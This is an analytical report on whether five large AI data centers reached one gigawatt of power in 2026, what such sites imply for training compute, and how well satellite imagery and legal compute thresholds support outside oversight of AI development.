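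A lack of electricity delayed the site. Many of the servers are in tents powered by nearby gas plants, and Meta finished tents faster than the plants could power them. By the end of August, Epoch AI found that the 12 northern tents looked complete but had no working power plant. It estimated the site's IT power at 471 MW, which included the four southern tents that were running.

The database now shows 676 MW because Epoch AI expected two of the plants to be fully operational by 30 November. It inferred that date from planning documents with phrases such as "late 2026". Drone footage from September showed the northern plant's turbines in place but not running. If that plant is late, the true capacity could still be close to the August figure.

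Even with 676 MW of IT power, the site's facility power is below one gigawatt. Epoch AI expects three buildings owned by the developer Vantage to raise IT power to 740 MW in January 2027, 804 MW in April and 868 MW in July. Facility power would then pass one gigawatt in January 2027 at a peak PUE of 1.4, or in July at 1.2, 8 to 14 months after the forecast month. IT power wouldn't reach one gigawatt until July 2028, when a third gas plant should allow the last six tents to run.

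### The score

None of the five sites passed one gigawatt of facility power by its forecast month. If Abilene's last buildings are running, three passed it later in the year, on average a little over three months late. Measured by IT power, two of the five reached one gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI was wrong that all five would cross by July, but it correctly forecast that the first site would cross in early 2026, and that New Carlisle would be first and Colossus 2 second.

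Construction delays caused the late dates at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. An overestimate caused the one at Fayetteville, and both contributed at Prometheus.

The count of three is uncertain because several estimates are near the threshold. If the factor-of-1.4 error is applied to the facility figures in the table, the chance of being above one gigawatt is 94–98% for Colossus 2, 80% for New Carlisle, 71–73% for Abilene, 21–42% for Prometheus and 15–33% for Fayetteville. These chances add up to an expected count of about three. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five sites are above one gigawatt is 2–8%. These calculations assume that peak PUE is known and that the listed buildings are running, so they leave out some of the uncertainty, especially at Abilene and Prometheus.

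### Other ways to count

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on about 5,000 data centers, ranks the largest sites differently. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that SemiAnalysis puts Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth. SemiAnalysis counts several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast networks let them train a model together. By that definition, Google may have had a one-gigawatt cluster before any of the five sites reached one gigawatt.

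Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one site. In SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, the Omaha cluster consists of three campuses about 15 miles (24 km) apart and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away, far beyond Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 10 km for a single site. The Columbus sites together exceed one gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis estimates that only about 500 MW of that is for AI. SemiAnalysis also called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (2025), before the site had reached that threshold. That ranking conflicts with New Carlisle being first, but it doesn't affect whether each of the five sites reached one gigawatt.

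Different site boundaries would shift some of the dates. If Epoch AI counted both Colossus sites as one, the combined site would have had 830 MW of IT power in April, or 1,162 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. It would have passed one gigawatt two months earlier than Colossus 2 did, though still after February. Prometheus is already defined broadly and stretches the full length of a business park, including buildings owned by other companies. A narrower definition would leave it further below one gigawatt.

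Data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be about 750 to 1,000 MW at New Carlisle and 690 to 940 MW at Abilene. Only Colossus 2, at roughly 900 to 1,400 MW, is likely to average more than a gigawatt. The forecast was about capacity, so this doesn't affect its score, but a one-gigawatt data center typically draws less than a gigawatt from the grid on average.

A more serious concern is that Epoch AI made the forecast and also supplies most of the data for judging it. Its revisions during the year don't suggest that it favored its own predictions. It moved its date for Colossus 2 later in January, and in April it did the same for Abilene and removed buildings from its Prometheus entry. However, its database counts some buildings as operational once their estimated dates arrive, even if no new image or company statement confirms it. The latest increases at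 New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus all rest on such dates. Without them, Abilene has 618 MW of IT power and falls below one gigawatt of facility power, which reduces the number of sites that reached one gigawatt to two of the five. New Carlisle would still pass with its March estimate of 1,092 MW, which outside analysis by Cleanview supports.

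## What gigawatt sites mean for training compute and for oversight

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A company with more chips can perform more operations, so the size of the largest sites roughly limits how much compute a model can be trained with. These sites are also easy to see, and some researchers hope to use them to monitor AI development from outside.

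### The record for a single site

In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That rate, 3.3 times a year, is faster than the nine-month doubling that Pilz and colleagues found for earlier systems. The record changed hands several times.

| Date | Largest site | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
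| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

The growth rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times to reflect their likely errors, and 90% of the resulting trends grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, which means doubling every five to ten months.

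Most of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more electricity. The record for IT power has doubled about every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record for computing capacity at a single site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100e, and expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight would then reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, almost exactly the fitted trend's value for the record in early December.

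If the other projections hold, growth will slow for a while. The trend reaches nearly 4 million H100e in October 2027, twice the projected size of Goodnight, and about 5.3 million when Hyperion is due. Musk has promised to double the power of Colossus 2, which could close the gap, since the site would then have nearly 3 million H100e even without more efficient chips.

### What one site could train

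At 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100e, Colossus 2 has a peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction they achieve is called utilization, and it enters the calculation as follows:

training compute = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization × seconds

At an assumed 35% utilization, a single job on every chip at Colossus 2 would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 27 hours, and 8 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. Colossus 1, with the 100,000 H100e it had when it opened, would have taken 17 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At Colossus 2, that number of operations would take 19 hours at 50% utilization and 48 hours at 20%. Training in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the times, because the chips' peak speed is about half as high.

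The formula also gives the size of data center needed for a 90-day run. The power figures below assume chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, which has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

| Training compute (operations) | H100e needed for 90 days | IT power needed | Time using all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,900 | 1.6 MW | 2.7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 18,600 | 16 MW | 27 hours |
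| 10²⁷ | 186,000 | 157 MW | 11 days |
| 10²⁸ | 1,860,000 | 1,570 MW | 113 days |

### Why actual training runs are smaller

Recent models have used far less compute than a gigawatt site could provide. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 1.3% of Colossus 2. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability.

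The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification on X cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. During pretraining a model learns to predict text, and during reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and learns from the results.

Improvements in that later stage help explain how models can advance without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at predicting text after pretraining. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from more computing, since reinforcement learning needs chips too.

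Some runs could also be larger. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and that Anthropic's next larger model might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. Even that larger run would take only about five weeks on all of Colossus 2 at 35% utilization.

No company is likely to devote the whole site to one job for that long. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. AI companies also need chips to run finished models for customers and to test ideas before a large training run. A site's capacity is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next model, though it limits how much training, experimentation and customer use can happen there at once.

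### Training across several sites

A company can also get past the limit of one site by linking several. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, with a dedicated fiber network so they can work on the same training job. Amazon says Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, is spread across several US data centers. The best known is New Carlisle.

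In one common method, each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange and combine what their copies have learned to keep them in sync. A signal takes about six milliseconds to travel 1,100 km through fiber, which is short compared with a training step that lasts seconds. The amount of data is a harder problem, because the sites may have to exchange an update for every parameter in the model. Reinforcement learning puts less load on the link, since one site can generate attempts at tasks while another uses the results to update the model.

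Joining sites can change the ranking. Fairwater Atlanta has 769,000 H100e and Wisconsin has about 450,000, so together they have almost 60% more than Atlanta alone. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of two Amazon sites in Mississippi, which it projected in June would have a combined 680,000 H100e in September. Adding New Carlisle's 818,000 brings the total to about 1.5 million, the same as Colossus 2.

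These sums are upper limits. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon, and says companies have demonstrated them only at scales smaller than the largest sites. It also cautions that one data center may not operate as one training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. The record for a single site can therefore overstate or understate the largest training run a company could do.

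### What outsiders can check

The case for monitoring AI through data centers depends on large sites being few, slow to build and hard to hide. A gigawatt site costs around $30 billion and takes at least a year to build. The five sites in the forecast account for 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI now tracks, so outsiders who watched only those five would follow a substantial part of the industry's largest projects.

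The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one of several ways to verify a future international agreement on AI. According to its study, anyone can buy them for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The study's Ajman case exposed a false claim about construction, and in January Epoch AI corrected Musk's false claim about capacity.

Both of those companies had announced their projects. Huawei's campus in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because researchers had to work out which buildings held AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. From the cooling on four buildings elsewhere on the campus,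 they estimated 286 MW of IT power.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which indicated that the blades were moving. They concluded that three of the four buildings were operating and expected the last to start by December.

Cottier and Bye could not identify the chips from the images, so they inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They calculated that this was 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then estimated at about 1.1 million H100e. It is 5.5% of the current estimate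 of 1,475,000 H100e, and the top of the interval is just under 10%.

If the four buildings are equal in size, the three that are running have about 215 MW, or 17% of Colossus 2's IT power. This differs from the ratio of the sites' computing capacity mostly because Nvidia's newer chips deliver about three times as much computing per megawatt. Outsiders who know a site's power but not its chips could be wrong about its computing capacity by a similar factor.

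The Horinger estimate is good enough to rule out a Chinese rival to Colossus 2 at that location, but it is weaker evidence about China as a whole. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. However, they estimate that Horinger had used just 11% of the 910C chips sold. The rest are elsewhere, and many small sites could together hold far more computing power than one large campus.

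### What the images leave out

Epoch AI estimates, with a wide margin of error, that its database now covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. In its June analysis, it estimated coverage at 26% as of the end of March, based on 5.2 million H100e operating at sites it knew and 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. Coverage has probably improved as researchers added sites, but at the central estimate of 46%, the most detailed public database still omits more than half of the world's capacity.

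Researchers prioritize the largest data centers, so much of what they miss is probably at smaller ones. Epoch AI says sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50–100 MW because a smaller data center may occupy an existing building or a city block, with none of the usual features visible from above.

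A small site is enough for a training run of the size Kaplan described. With chips like those at Colossus 2, performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 16 MW. Even with less efficient chips, Horinger could complete such a run in about three weeks under the same assumptions.

Some larger buildings are also difficult to assess. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard design, yet a typical Amazon building at New Carlisle holds the equivalent of about 45,000 H100 GPUs, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 37 days.

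Outside the United States, fewer documents are available to fill these gaps. Epoch AI notes that the publication of permits varies by local government and especially between countries. The visual clues also differ, since Chinese data centers often enclose their substations in ordinary rectangular buildings. The confidence interval for Horinger spans a factor of almost four, even though Huawei had described the site in public documents.

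For oversight, how a site is used may matter more than its size. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use, because cloud companies often keep those contracts secret. The best-known AI developers together also use only part of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and adding the AI labs at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

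Kaplan's statement made some supporters of monitoring more pessimistic. BackslashN called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would force companies to publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need only 10²⁶ operations to train, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters.

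Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that a developer using this year's better training methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors. That leaves some role for monitoring, but better algorithms will keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of capability.

### Site power and legal thresholds

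Several laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

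Knowing that a site has a gigawatt of power is almost no help in determining whether a model has crossed either threshold. The thresholds count operations over a model's whole development, perhaps over months and at several sites, while power capacity limits only how fast a site can perform them. Colossus 2 could train a model past the California threshold in a little over a day, and a 16 MW data center could do so in three months. Colossus 2 could also serve customers for a year without training anything.

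Site monitoring would be more useful for enforcing a much higher limit on training compute. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 157 MW, well within the range where satellite images work, and a run of 10²⁸ needs more power than any single site now has. Developers could still get around such a limit by splitting the work across sites or taking longer, since 10²⁷ operations spread over a year need only about 39 MW.

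Lowering the legal thresholds to keep up with better algorithms can burden smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument in November 2026 about a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, but gives no source. By Kaplan's account, most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, and may not have exceeded even 10²⁵. Raising the federal threshold to California's 10²⁶ would therefore exclude some frontier models.

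*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should then examine through tests and risk assessments. It also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. A developer's own records are much more useful than the size of its data centers for identifying these models.

SB 53 already depends mainly on information from companies. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. Satellite images can help verify a company's claims about its buildings or capacity, but only the company has a record of how many operations a training run used.

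In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report measures including how they allocate their computing. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could check how much of each site's computing went into training a particular model, even at sites too small for satellite analysts to notice.
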